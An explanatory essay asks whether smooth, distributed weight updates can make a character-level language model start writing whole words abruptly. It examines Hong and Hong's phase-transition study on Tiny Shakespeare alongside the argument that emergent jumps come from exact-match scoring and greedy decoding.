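# Can gradual, distributed weight updates make a language model start producing whole words suddenly?

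## How a character-level model learns, and what "sudden" can mean

A character-level language model is a neural network that reads and writes text one character at a time, with no list of words. To write "you", it must get three letters right in a row and then a space. Early in training, it produces strings of random letters. Fragments like "yo" come later, then whole words, and the change from fragments to words can happen within a small part of the training run. This is puzzling because training changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in a long series of very small steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the change as a phase transition, the physics term for events like the boiling of water. Other researchers attribute jumps of this kind to the way people score the output. Still others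 hold that many small changes inside a network can add up to a real jump.

### Predicting the next character

Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every character in its alphabet. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The word "you" in a training text then supplies several small tests. After "y" the right answer is "o", after "yo" it is "u", and after "you" it is usually a space. The per-character probability is the probability that the model gives to the right answer when the text before it is also right. The chance of finishing the word from its first letter is a product of three such numbers:

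P("ou" and a space | "y") = p("o" | "y") × p("u" | "yo") × p(space | "you")

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct character, averaged over the text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a tiny model on 32,000 first names. The model has 4,192 weights and 27 possible symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name). Guessing evenly among the symbols gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 updates the loss is around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the right symbol, up from just under 4%. This modest gain is enough for the model to invent names such as "kamon" and "karai".

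The program is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. To predict the "u" in "you", it needs more than the current letter, because an "o" after "t" or "n" is usually followed by a different character. A transformer gets information about earlier letters through its attention heads. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each position up to and including the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The weights add up to 1 and form the head's attention pattern. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. At the "o" in "you", a useful head would put much of its weight on the "y".

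### One update

An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An update then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Andrej Karpathy, 2015) illustrates this with a network learning to spell "hello" from a four-letter alphabet. After "h", the network gives the correct letter "e" a score of 2.2, and gives the wrong letters "h", "l" and "o" scores of 1.0, −3.0 and 4.1. One update might raise the 2.2 to 2.3. If the other scores stay the same, the probability of "e" rises from 12.5% to 13.6%.

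A setting called the learning rate mostly determines how far a weight moves. With Adam, a common update rule, a weight seldom moves much further than the learning rate in one step, because the rule divides each weight's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. In Karpathy's name generator, the learning rate starts at 0.01 and shrinks steadily towards zero. The weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 0.08.

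Chance therefore enters at the start and again in the order of the training text. A number called the random seed fixes both, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much of a curve is due to chance. Researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. These are usually all that remains of a run, so their spacing limits how precisely anyone can measure the speed of a change. If "you" is absent at update 200 and common at update 250, the change may have taken anywhere from one to fifty updates.

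### From probabilities to text

Two common ways to generate text from a model are sampling, which draws each character at random according to its probability, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable character. If the three probabilities for "you" are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, sampling completes the word after about 34% of the "y"s in that context, while greedy decoding completes it every time.

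Greedy text can also make a model look worse than it is. When Karpathy trained a model on Paul Graham's essays and turned the randomness almost to zero, the output kept repeating "the same thing that was a startup". *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports that early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, produced greedy outputs for many prompts that were just one token repeated, such as a line break.

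The choice matters for anything that looks sudden. Suppose the four scores from the "hello" example apply to the point after "yo", with 2.2 for the correct "u" and 4.1 for the space. Greedy decoding then prints the fragment "yo". If each update adds 0.1 to the score of "u" and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "u" is 46% after 18 updates, and the output is still "yo". After 20 updates, the probability has risen to 51% without any jump, and the output is "you" every time.

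### What the text looks like during training

Karpathy's 2015 post contains the best-known record of a character-level model learning to produce words. Karpathy trained the model on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and generated a sample every 100 updates. The model was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM carries information forward in a running memory and has no attention heads.

| Iteration | From the sample | What had appeared |
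|---|---|---|
| 100 | tyntd-iafhatawiaoihrdemot | Jumbled letters, with spaces between some of them |
| 300 | "Tmont thithey" fomesscerliund | Word-sized strings, quotation marks, full stops |
| 500 | we counter. He stutn co des. | Short common words such as "we", "He", "His" and "and" |
| 700 | Aftair fall unsuch that the hall for Prince Velzonski's | More English-like text |
| 1,200 | "Kite vouch!" he repeated by her door. | Longer words, question and exclamation marks |
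| 2,000 | "Why do what that day," replied Natasha | Mostly correct spelling, and names |

His summary is that the model first finds the pattern of words and spaces and then "rapidly starts to learn the words", short ones before long ones. The order is plausible and easy to see in the samples, but there is much less evidence for "rapidly". The post shows a few lines from each stage of one run and gives no counts, so we can't compare the speed of this change with that of any other. The samples are also consistent with slower learning, since short words are there by iteration 500, longer ones by 1,200, and the spelling is still improving at 2,000. Any sudden jump would have been in particular words, at different times.

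### Weights, probabilities and text

The same run can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on what one plots. The weights move in small steps throughout, but the text can change abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, as "yo" changed to "you" above, and so can any score that counts a word as either right or wrong. The model uses its weights to compute the probabilities from which it picks each character, and the real disagreement is about whether those probabilities change smoothly or abruptly.

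A single ordinary update cannot do much to a probability. The network is a chain of smooth operations, so for a small enough step the change in a probability *p* is close to a sum over all the weights:

Δp ≈ Σᵢ (∂p/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ

Here Δwᵢ is the change in weight *i*, and ∂p/∂wᵢ is how strongly *p* responds to it. Softmax also limits the change in *p*, because when one score changes by a small amount Δs, its probability changes by roughly p(1 − p)Δs, and p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. Raising the score for "u" by 0.1 can therefore add at most about 2.5 percentage points to its probability.

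In this sum, small changes distributed across many weights can add up to a sizeable effect if they push the score the same way. Hong and Hong's model has about 3.6 million weights. If each contributed one ten-millionth to the score for "u" in a single update, the total would be 0.36, more than three times the step in the "hello" example, and nobody inspecting the weights one by one would notice. The formula also doesn't limit how the responses ∂p/∂wᵢ change during training, so they may be tiny for hundreds of updates and then grow.

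Since a probability does not leap in one update, "sudden" has two usable meanings. A change can be fast relative to the whole run, taking perhaps 20 updates out of several hundred. Or it can become sharper as the system grows, so that a larger model or data set would show a narrower jump. Strictly, neither meaning involves a discontinuity, because a run made of separate updates has no continuous curve to break.

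### Phase transitions and crossovers

The second meaning comes from physics. In a phase transition, the order parameter, a quantity that shows which state a system is in, changes abruptly as a control such as temperature passes a threshold. Hong and Hong give the example of water, whose density changes sharply at the boiling point even though the forces between its molecules vary smoothly. In theory, the change is discontinuous only with infinitely many molecules. In any finite amount of water, it is spread over a very narrow temperature range, which shrinks as the amount grows.

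A crossover is a fast change that never sharpens in this way. For example, water above its critical pressure (about 218 atmospheres) does not boil, but heating still lowers its density quickly over a fairly narrow temperature range. That range is the same however much water there is.

An S-shaped curve makes the difference exact. Let a score *m* rise during training as

m(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

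where *t* counts updates, t₀ is the midpoint and *k* sets the steepness. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k updates. In a phase transition *k* grows without limit as the system gets larger, and in a crossover it levels off. One model trained on one data set yields one value of *k*, so a single steep curve, however steep, is compatible with both.

Machine-learning papers often call any fast change a "phase transition". In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires ruling out artefacts of measurement and finite size, finding an order parameter that tracks an identifiable mechanism, and testing whether the change becomes sharper or more stable as one varies factors such as the data or the width of the network. Physicists call their methods for testing this "finite-size scaling".

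### Abrupt learning and grokking

Abrupt learning is a long plateau in the training loss followed by a rapid drop. Gopalani and Hu produced it in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Given a row of 16 numbers, the model had to copy the first and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every update used 256 fresh examples, so the model had no fixed set to memorise, and its loss was practically the same on training data and new data. The share of attention that went to the correct positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell. Between updates 50 and 150 it rose noticeably while the loss hardly moved, which is a case of hidden progress. Loss is a continuous measure, so scoring answers as right or wrong cannot account for the drop.

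Grokking is late generalisation. The model fits a fixed training set almost perfectly but does badly on new examples for a long time before it does well on them. Zhao defines grokking by this long delay between near-perfect training accuracy and near-perfect test accuracy. The usual setting is a table of sums in modular arithmetic, which a network can memorise long before it computes the rule. Abruptness is a secondary feature, though *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers consider a case more typical if test performance jumps, "at least under a particular metric such as accuracy". *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when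 the curves look similar.

Word formation doesn't fit grokking or abrupt learning well. Words appear long before a model has fitted its training text, which rules out grokking. In Hong and Hong's experiment, the loss curve was smooth, with no plateau and drop when words appeared, so word formation is not a plain case of abrupt learning either. Findings about modular arithmetic or moving sums show what networks can do, but not what happened when a model learned to write "you".

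### The question in its exact form

In their literature review, Hong and Hong write that the abrupt acquisition of multi-character words "can arise from smooth, distributed updates". They draw this expectation from Forrest's work on emergent computation. In their own study, they measured the generated text and left open how its statistics relate to changes inside the network.

The question can be split into two parts that evidence could settle. First, when a model starts to write "you" during training, do the probabilities of "o", "u" and the closing space rise much faster than they do before and after? Second, if they do, does the rise come from small changes across many weights rather than from a single head or small group of weights?

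Testing the first part requires measuring the model's probabilities at closely spaced checkpoints, for several seeds, and comparing them with a null model in which every prediction improves steadily. Testing the second requires experiments inside the network, such as undoing the changes in one component at a time and checking whether "you" falls back to "yo". Even if the answer to both is yes, whether to call the change a "phase transition" would still depend on what happens in larger systems.

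## The case that word formation is a phase transition

Most earlier reports of sudden learning came from very large language models, and the jumps appeared on graphs with computation on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so a rise that needs ten times as much computation can look like a step. Hong and Hong report that a small model also changes suddenly, that the change is visible when training time is plotted on a linear scale, and that it can come early in training.

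The idea goes back to Tao Hong's *Coherent Wave Dynamics and Language Generation of a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023). Hong stopped the training of a small character-level model at three points and generated 20,000 characters from each version. In the least trained version, correct words were scattered at random and misspelled ones came at more even intervals. In the best trained version this pattern was reversed, and Hong called the change "phase-transition-like". Three points are too few to show how fast the change happens, so Hong and Hong followed the same kind of model through the early part of training.

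### The experiment

Their transformer has 8 layers, 6 attention heads per layer, about 3.6 million weights and a context window of 128 characters. They trained it on Tiny Shakespeare, a file of about 1.1 million characters with 65 different symbols. They did five training runs of 600 steps, each with a different random seed, and generated 30,000 characters at every checkpoint.

They then split the text at spaces and punctuation, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in Tiny Shakespeare. By this rule, "computer" is an error. The rule tests only spelling, so "the the the" counts as three correct words.

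### The measures

Two of the measures describe the words themselves. The mean length of the correct words is

L = (total characters in correct words) / (number of correct words)

The other measure is the number of different words, which Hong and Hong count separately for correct and incorrect words. If the correct words in a sample are "a", "to", "to" and "you", their mean length is two letters and there are three different correct words.

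The other two measures describe how evenly the words are spread through the text. Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words and count the correct words in each. If correct words turned up independently and at random, like raindrops on paving stones, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per window, the chance of finding exactly *n* would be

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

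In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. The index of dispersion compares the two:

D = σ² / μ

Here σ² is the variance of the counts and μ is their mean. Windows with 4, 5, 5 and 6 correct words have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5, so D is 0.1. The words are spaced much more evenly than they would be by chance, which physicists call sub-Poisson. Windows with 0, 2, 5 and 13 correct words have the same mean but a D of 4.9, because the words come in clusters.

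The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole shape of the observed counts, p(n), with the Poisson distribution that has the same mean:

KL = Σₙ p(n) log [p(n) / P(n)]

It is zero only if the two match exactly, so it can detect a difference that D misses, such as counts that cluster around two values while their variance still equals their mean. Hong and Hong also calculate both measures for the incorrect words.

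### What changed during training

Hong and Hong place the transition at steps 230 to 250. Around that time, the mean length of correct words rises along an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5. The words are still short, but single letters no longer dominate. The most frequent words changed as follows.

| Step | Most frequent output | Different incorrect words | Different correct words |
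|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Single letters and malformed fragments | Level since the start | Levelling off after fast early growth |
| 250 | "to", "is" and "my", among many errors | At their peak | Starting to grow fast again |
| 350 | "you", "the" and "and" | Falling | Growing fast |
| 500 | Common words in stable proportions | Few | Still growing |

The word "you" is the clearest example. Early on, the text contains many standalone "y"s. Then "yo" appears for a while, and near the transition "you" rises sharply in frequency as "y" and "yo" decline. The rise and decline are largely the same event, because each time the model continues "yo" with a "u" instead of a space, the text gains a "you" and loses a "yo".

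The spacing of the words changes too. Correct words start close to random, with D near 1, and end up sub-Poisson. Their KL divergence is low at first, climbs steeply between steps 230 and 250, and stays high. Incorrect words start as repetitive fragments at even intervals and end up rare and scattered.

The loss curve is smooth throughout, both on the training text and on the validation text, which the model does not train on. But in Tao Hong's earlier run, the model still got much better at its task over the period in which words appeared. Its training loss fell from 2.45 at step 100 to 1.45 at step 1,000, so the typical probability of the right character rose from about 9% to about 23%.

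### How long the change took, and how the text was made

Hong and Hong use "step" and "epoch" interchangeably. An epoch is normally one full pass through the training text, which takes many updates, so the difference matters a great deal to a claim about speed.

Tao Hong's study has the same ambiguity, but it includes enough numbers to resolve it. Each update used 64 passages of 128 characters, or 8,192 characters. The training text had 1,003,854 characters, so a full pass would take about 123 updates and 100 passes would take more than 12,000. But the loss after 100 "epochs" was still 2.45, which is far too high for a model of this size after 12,000 updates, so an "epoch" is almost certainly a single update. If the later experiment used the same settings, the interval from 230 to 250 is 20 updates long and covers about 164,000 characters. If epochs were full passes, it would be about 2,450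 updates long.

Hong and Hong's description of how they generated the text is harder to make sense of, because it gives a temperature of 1.0 alongside greedy decoding. Temperature divides all the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, and at 1.0 sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Temperature makes no difference to greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, because the highest score is still the highest after the division.

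The early output is full of repeated fragments ("th, th, th"), which is typical of greedy decoding, but the large variety of misspellings suggests sampling. The difference matters because greedy decoding can produce a sharp rise in "you" without a jump in the probabilities. If the output was sampled, the rise would have to come from the probabilities, which would be much better evidence for a transition.

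### The argument from agreement

Hong and Hong's main evidence is that several measures change together. Physicists look for the same pattern in phase transitions. At a magnetic transition, for example, the heat capacity, the magnetisation and the distance over which atoms align all behave unusually at the same temperature. Hong and Hong argue that an artefact in one measure would not appear in all the others at the same time. They think the joint change also answers the objection that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, since dispersion and KL divergence are continuous measures.

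This argument is reasonable, but the measures are much less independent than a physicist's instruments. Hong and Hong calculate all of them from the same generated text, after sorting every word into correct or incorrect. The sorting is all-or-nothing, so "yo" counts as incorrect however likely the "u" was. When "you" replaces "yo", the text gains a correct word and loses an incorrect one, the mean length goes up, and the counts for that window change. If 15 words in a window of 21 are correct, the other 6 are incorrect, so the two dispersion curves can't move independently either. The agreement between the measures is good evidence that the text changed during this period, but not that it changed faster than it would have if spelling had improved steadily.

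Word formation as a whole also took longer than the 20 steps from 230 to 250, though some of the curves may well have a sharp feature near step 240. The number of different correct words grows fastest from step 250 to step 400. Hong and Hong describe the model at step 300 as still approaching the transition, with correct words scattered almost at random, and place step 350 inside the transition. A change that lasts from step 230 to step 400 takes up more than a quarter of the run.

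### The argument from temporary worsening

Their other main argument is that the model gets worse before it gets better. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, because a very small ice crystal takes more energy to form than it releases. The water has to get over this energy barrier before it can freeze. Physicists call a transition between two stable states "first-order" when a barrier separates them, and Hong and Hong believe that their model went through something similar.

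Their evidence is that the variety of incorrect words peaks near step 250, above its level over the previous 100 steps. The spacing of correct words also briefly becomes more random. They interpret this to mean that the model has to produce many wrong combinations, such as "th", "yo" and "ou", before it can settle on the ones that make words. They take the idea of a barrier from a theory of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which a memorised solution competes with a general one. They also conclude that a temporary rise in errors may come just before an improvement, so it is not always a reason to stop training.

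However, a model can make a greater variety of errors while making fewer errors overall. Suppose one sample consists of "th" repeated 1,000 times, and another has 600 correct words and 400 different misspellings. The second sample is better, but it contains 400 different incorrect words and the first contains only one. A peak in the variety of errors could therefore come from a model that was improving all along.

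The loss is also evidence against the simplest kind of barrier, where the network has to pass through worse predictions to reach better ones. Such a barrier should have made the loss rise for a while, and it did not rise. There could still be a barrier in some other quantity, such as the "effective potential" in the theory of grokking, but Hong and Hong did not measure one.

### Why smooth updates would not rule out a transition

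The transition does not require a sudden change in the weights. Hong and Hong write that it is abrupt "not because learning suddenly accelerates" but because the model switches to composing words after a period of producing fragments. In their analogy with physics, training time corresponds to temperature, and the word statistics are the order parameters.

They cite two older works to support the general idea. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could easily predict from the laws for a few of them. One of his examples compares molecules of different sizes. Ammonia is shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice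 as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does. The same laws apply to all four molecules, but their behaviour is so different that a chemist can treat the shape of sugar as fixed.

Anderson adds that matter in very large systems goes through mathematically sharp phase transitions. This supports Hong and Hong's view that gradual behaviour in the parts is compatible with a sharp change in the whole. But in Anderson's account, the transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and Hong and Hong tested only one size of model. Anderson also cautioned that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and truly complex biological or cultural ones.

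The phrase "smooth, distributed updates" draws on the other work, *Emergent computation* (1990), the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest's introduction to a set of conference papers. Hiebeler (1990) quotes its definition in *Emergent Computation (Steph's defs)*, a post to an online discussion group. An emergent computation needs a collection of agents that each follow explicit instructions, interactions among them that form large-scale patterns, and a natural way to interpret those patterns as computations.

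A neural network fits this description fairly well. Each weight follows the same update rule, which contains nothing about words. The weights act together to produce text, and readers recognise some of the strings as English. No single weight has to store the word "you" for the network to write it.

Forrest did not mean that anything mysterious happens. Hiebeler quotes a remark that the concept "cannot contribute magical computational properties". Brunner (2002), in *What's Emergent in Emergent Computing?*, also reads the definition as ruling out large-scale properties that the parts cannot explain. Cellular automata are a standard example. Each cell in a grid changes according to the states of its neighbours, and every pattern on the grid, however surprising, follows from that rule.

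However, the definition contains no condition about speed. A pattern that takes shape slowly over a whole run is as emergent as one that appears within 20 updates. Forrest's work therefore helps explain how an ability can be distributed over many simple parts, but it gives no reason to expect the ability to arrive abruptly. Hong and Hong write that abrupt word learning "can arise" from smooth, distributed updates, but they do not test this possibility.

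### Limits that the study acknowledges

Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested only one model design on one data set. They expect other ways of generating text to shift the apparent transition but not remove it. They note that their spelling rule misclassifies valid words that don't appear in Shakespeare. They also leave open how the word statistics relate to attention patterns and other internal changes.

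The most important omission is finite-size scaling, which the study leaves to future work while saying it would help to separate a true critical phenomenon from a simple threshold effect. The study also says that future work must decide whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Both statements are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with its claims that temporary worsening is "diagnostic of first-order phase transitions" and that agreement among the measures rules out artefacts.

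One standard test for a first-order transition is to heat and then cool a material to see whether it switches at a different temperature on the way back, an effect called hysteresis. Training time only runs forwards, so an equivalent test for a language model would also need a different experiment, using a control that can be both raised and lowered.

### Errors in the references

The reference list contains several mistakes. Forrest's introduction has the wrong title, though the journal and pages are correct. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) is misattributed to Miller, Zhang and Ganguli and has the wrong preprint number.

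That work is also only distantly related to the question about words. Tamai and colleagues mainly studied how signals pass through the layers of a network with random weights. In one phase, two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and if they become identical, they stay identical in every later layer. In the other phase, small differences grow. Tamai and colleagues varied the width of their networks and applied finite-size scaling, which shows that such a test is possible for neural networks, but not that learning to spell would pass it.

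The error that matters most for the argument involves *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which the list credits to Agarwal, Morcos and Krishnamurthy. Hong and Hong present the paper as a close parallel to their own work, a case of abrupt reorganisation in a small model. They do mention that the model's internal representations were already changing while accuracy stayed flat. But the paper concludes that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a mechanism in the weights, "rather than being a sudden shift".

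Nanda and colleagues based this on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Accuracy on new sums rose steeply after about 10,000 passes through the training data, but two measures of the underlying method had already been improving continuously. The wrong names don't affect the word counts from Tiny Shakespeare. But the parallel itself is evidence that a score can jump while the ability behind it grows gradually.

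## The case that the jump lies in the measurement

The best-known dispute over whether a score can jump while the underlying ability grows gradually concerns much larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and present in large ones. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They called this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from the smaller systems.

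One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training computation, then scores jumped at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at 68 billion. Each score comes from a separate, fully trained model, not a checkpoint from one run. But an answer of several digits resembles a word in that one wrong character makes it wrong.

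Wei and colleagues warned that exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, may make many small improvements look like a sudden one. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this warning into a mathematical model and tested it.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The model starts from the finding that loss tends to fall smoothly as language models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the loss by the same factor:

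loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here *N* is the number of weights, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

If an answer has *L* tokens and the model must get all of them right, the chance of success is about

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Suppose a model with a billion weights has a loss of 1, and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. The results for a five-token answer are then as follows.

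| Weights | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The smallest model gets more than a third of the tokens right, but it appears unable to do the task at all if only perfect answers count. The last column approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance is about L(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises, with no flat stretch at the start.

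### The same arithmetic for words

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes the tokens of an answer are independent, which is not really true. This matters less for words, because multiplying the probabilities a character-level model assigns to a word's characters gives the exact chance of sampling that word. The only approximation is using the same *p* for every character.

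Once the model has written "y", it needs three correct predictions to complete "you", counting the closing space. An eight-letter word requires eight correct predictions after its first letter.

| Per-character probability | Three-letter word | Eight-letter word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 66% |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the short word becomes about 4 times as common and the long one about 43 times as common. Steady improvement in spelling is therefore enough to make short words appear before long ones, as they did in Karpathy's samples from a network trained on *War and Peace*. The long words can appear without any special change inside the network.

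### How much a product can steepen a curve

There is a limit to what this can explain. The slope of the word's probability with respect to *p* is

d(p^L)/dp = L × p^(L−1)

Since *p* is at most 1, the slope is at most *L*. For "you" the slope is 3p², so the word's probability can never rise more than three times as fast as the probability of each character. While *p* is below about 0.58, the slope is less than 1 and the word's probability rises more slowly than *p*. If the three characters have different probabilities, the word's probability still can't rise more than three times as fast as the fastest-rising of them.

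The effect is usually smaller than this maximum. Suppose *p* rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over 100 updates, so it takes 80 updates to go from 10% to 90%. The probability of "you" rises from 10% to 90% in 50 updates, and that of the eight-letter word in 24. Taking the product shortens the rise considerably for long words but not much for short ones.

If the chance of completing "you" went from 10% to 80% in 20 updates, the typical per-character probability would have to rise from 46% to 93% over the same updates. That would be a fast change in the model's predictions, which the choice of score could not have created.

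If loss follows a power law in model size, requiring five correct tokens instead of one multiplies the loss in the exponent by five, which is equivalent to making the model smaller by a fixed factor, about 210 in the example above. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for model size, the product therefore moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. The five-token curve looks more like a jump because its flat beginning falls within the range of model sizes that people have trained.

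How steeply accuracy then rises depends on how fast the loss falls. For accuracy to go from 10% to 90% within a tenfold increase in model size, the loss would have to fall about 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. In the example, the loss only halves with each tenfold increase, so the same rise would take more than four such increases. The formula explains very well why small models score almost nothing, but a very steep rise requires either a loss that falls quickly or some additional cause.

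### Where greedy decoding adds a threshold

Greedy decoding is one such cause, and it can make the jump arbitrarily steep. Suppose a model has written "t" and needs "h" and then "e" to make "the". Its strongest alternatives are "o" after "t" and "a" after "th". The probabilities might change as follows.

| Update | After "t" | After "th" | Chance of sampling "he" | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
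| 200 | h 0.38, o 0.40 | e 0.41, a 0.43 | 16% | "to" |
| 210 | h 0.40, o 0.39 | e 0.42, a 0.43 | 17% | "tha" |
| 220 | h 0.42, o 0.38 | e 0.44, a 0.42 | 18% | "the" |

Sampling would produce "the" slightly more often at the end than at the start. Greedy decoding goes from never producing "the" to always producing it, because the correct character has become the most likely one at both positions. It produces "tha" in between, when the correct character is the most likely at only one of them.

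Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the same effect with an athlete who jumps a little higher each month of training. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply when their usual jump gets close to a metre. Zhao describes the general case as a score that grows smoothly with scale and a test that measures only whether the score has passed a threshold.

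In real text, the correct character can become the most probable one at different times in different contexts. If "u" did so after "yo" at times spread over 200 updates, greedy decoding would produce many small changes instead of one sharp one, and the total count of "you" would rise over those updates. But generated text also becomes context for what follows. When a greedy model falls into a loop of "th, th, th", thousands of characters can depend on one or two close decisions, so a single change in which character is most probable might transform the whole sample.

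Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, includes a measure called Multiple Choice Grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

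### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size, as earlier work had described. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by token edit distance instead, performance improved gradually with model size.

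This is strong evidence that the accuracy graph exaggerated the change, since the outputs were identical and only the scoring differed. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed quickly, because there was no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap. The token edit distance could have fallen steeply within that gap, and a graph of four points would not show it.

They also kept accuracy as the measure and generated more test questions. On the larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This result is more informative than the change of measure because it shows that accuracy had been rising at levels too low for the usual tests to detect.

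For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures. Two of them, Multiple Choice Grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. How much this proves depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use these two measures, since many of the jumps would appear under a very common measure even if it caused none of them.

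The LaMDA results avoid this problem because they come from scoring the same tasks in two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues had already found part of the reason. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers separated at about the scale where accuracy rose.

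Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose, in image models that had never shown any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted how many pictures had an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct pictures suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a measure can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

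One finding by Wei and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, they tried measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are less gradual than they sound. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words in the output with those in a reference text and multiplies the results. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. Wei and colleagues also used BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, to which this objection does not directly apply.

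Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that some jumps may appear by chance, because BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to about 88,000. The concern is still reasonable with the smaller number.

### Small tests

A test with *n* questions can't register a success rate between 0 and 1/*n*. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test 37% of the time. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has 32 questions, so each correct answer adds about three percentage points.

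Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way around this limit. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until a fixed number, usually one or two, are correct. Dividing that number by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the success rate, and allowing up to 100,000 attempts makes very low rates measurable. The team trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights and tested them on tasks including Emoji Movie, which other researchers had cited as a case of emergence. In this task, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis. The small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

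Hu and colleagues reject the idea that a smoother measure explains the jump away, because people still want to know why exact match rises when it does. Their method keeps the pass-or-fail rule but measures the pass rate more finely. Their results support the p^L model on most of the tasks they tried, although on some the curve accelerated more than p^L predicts.

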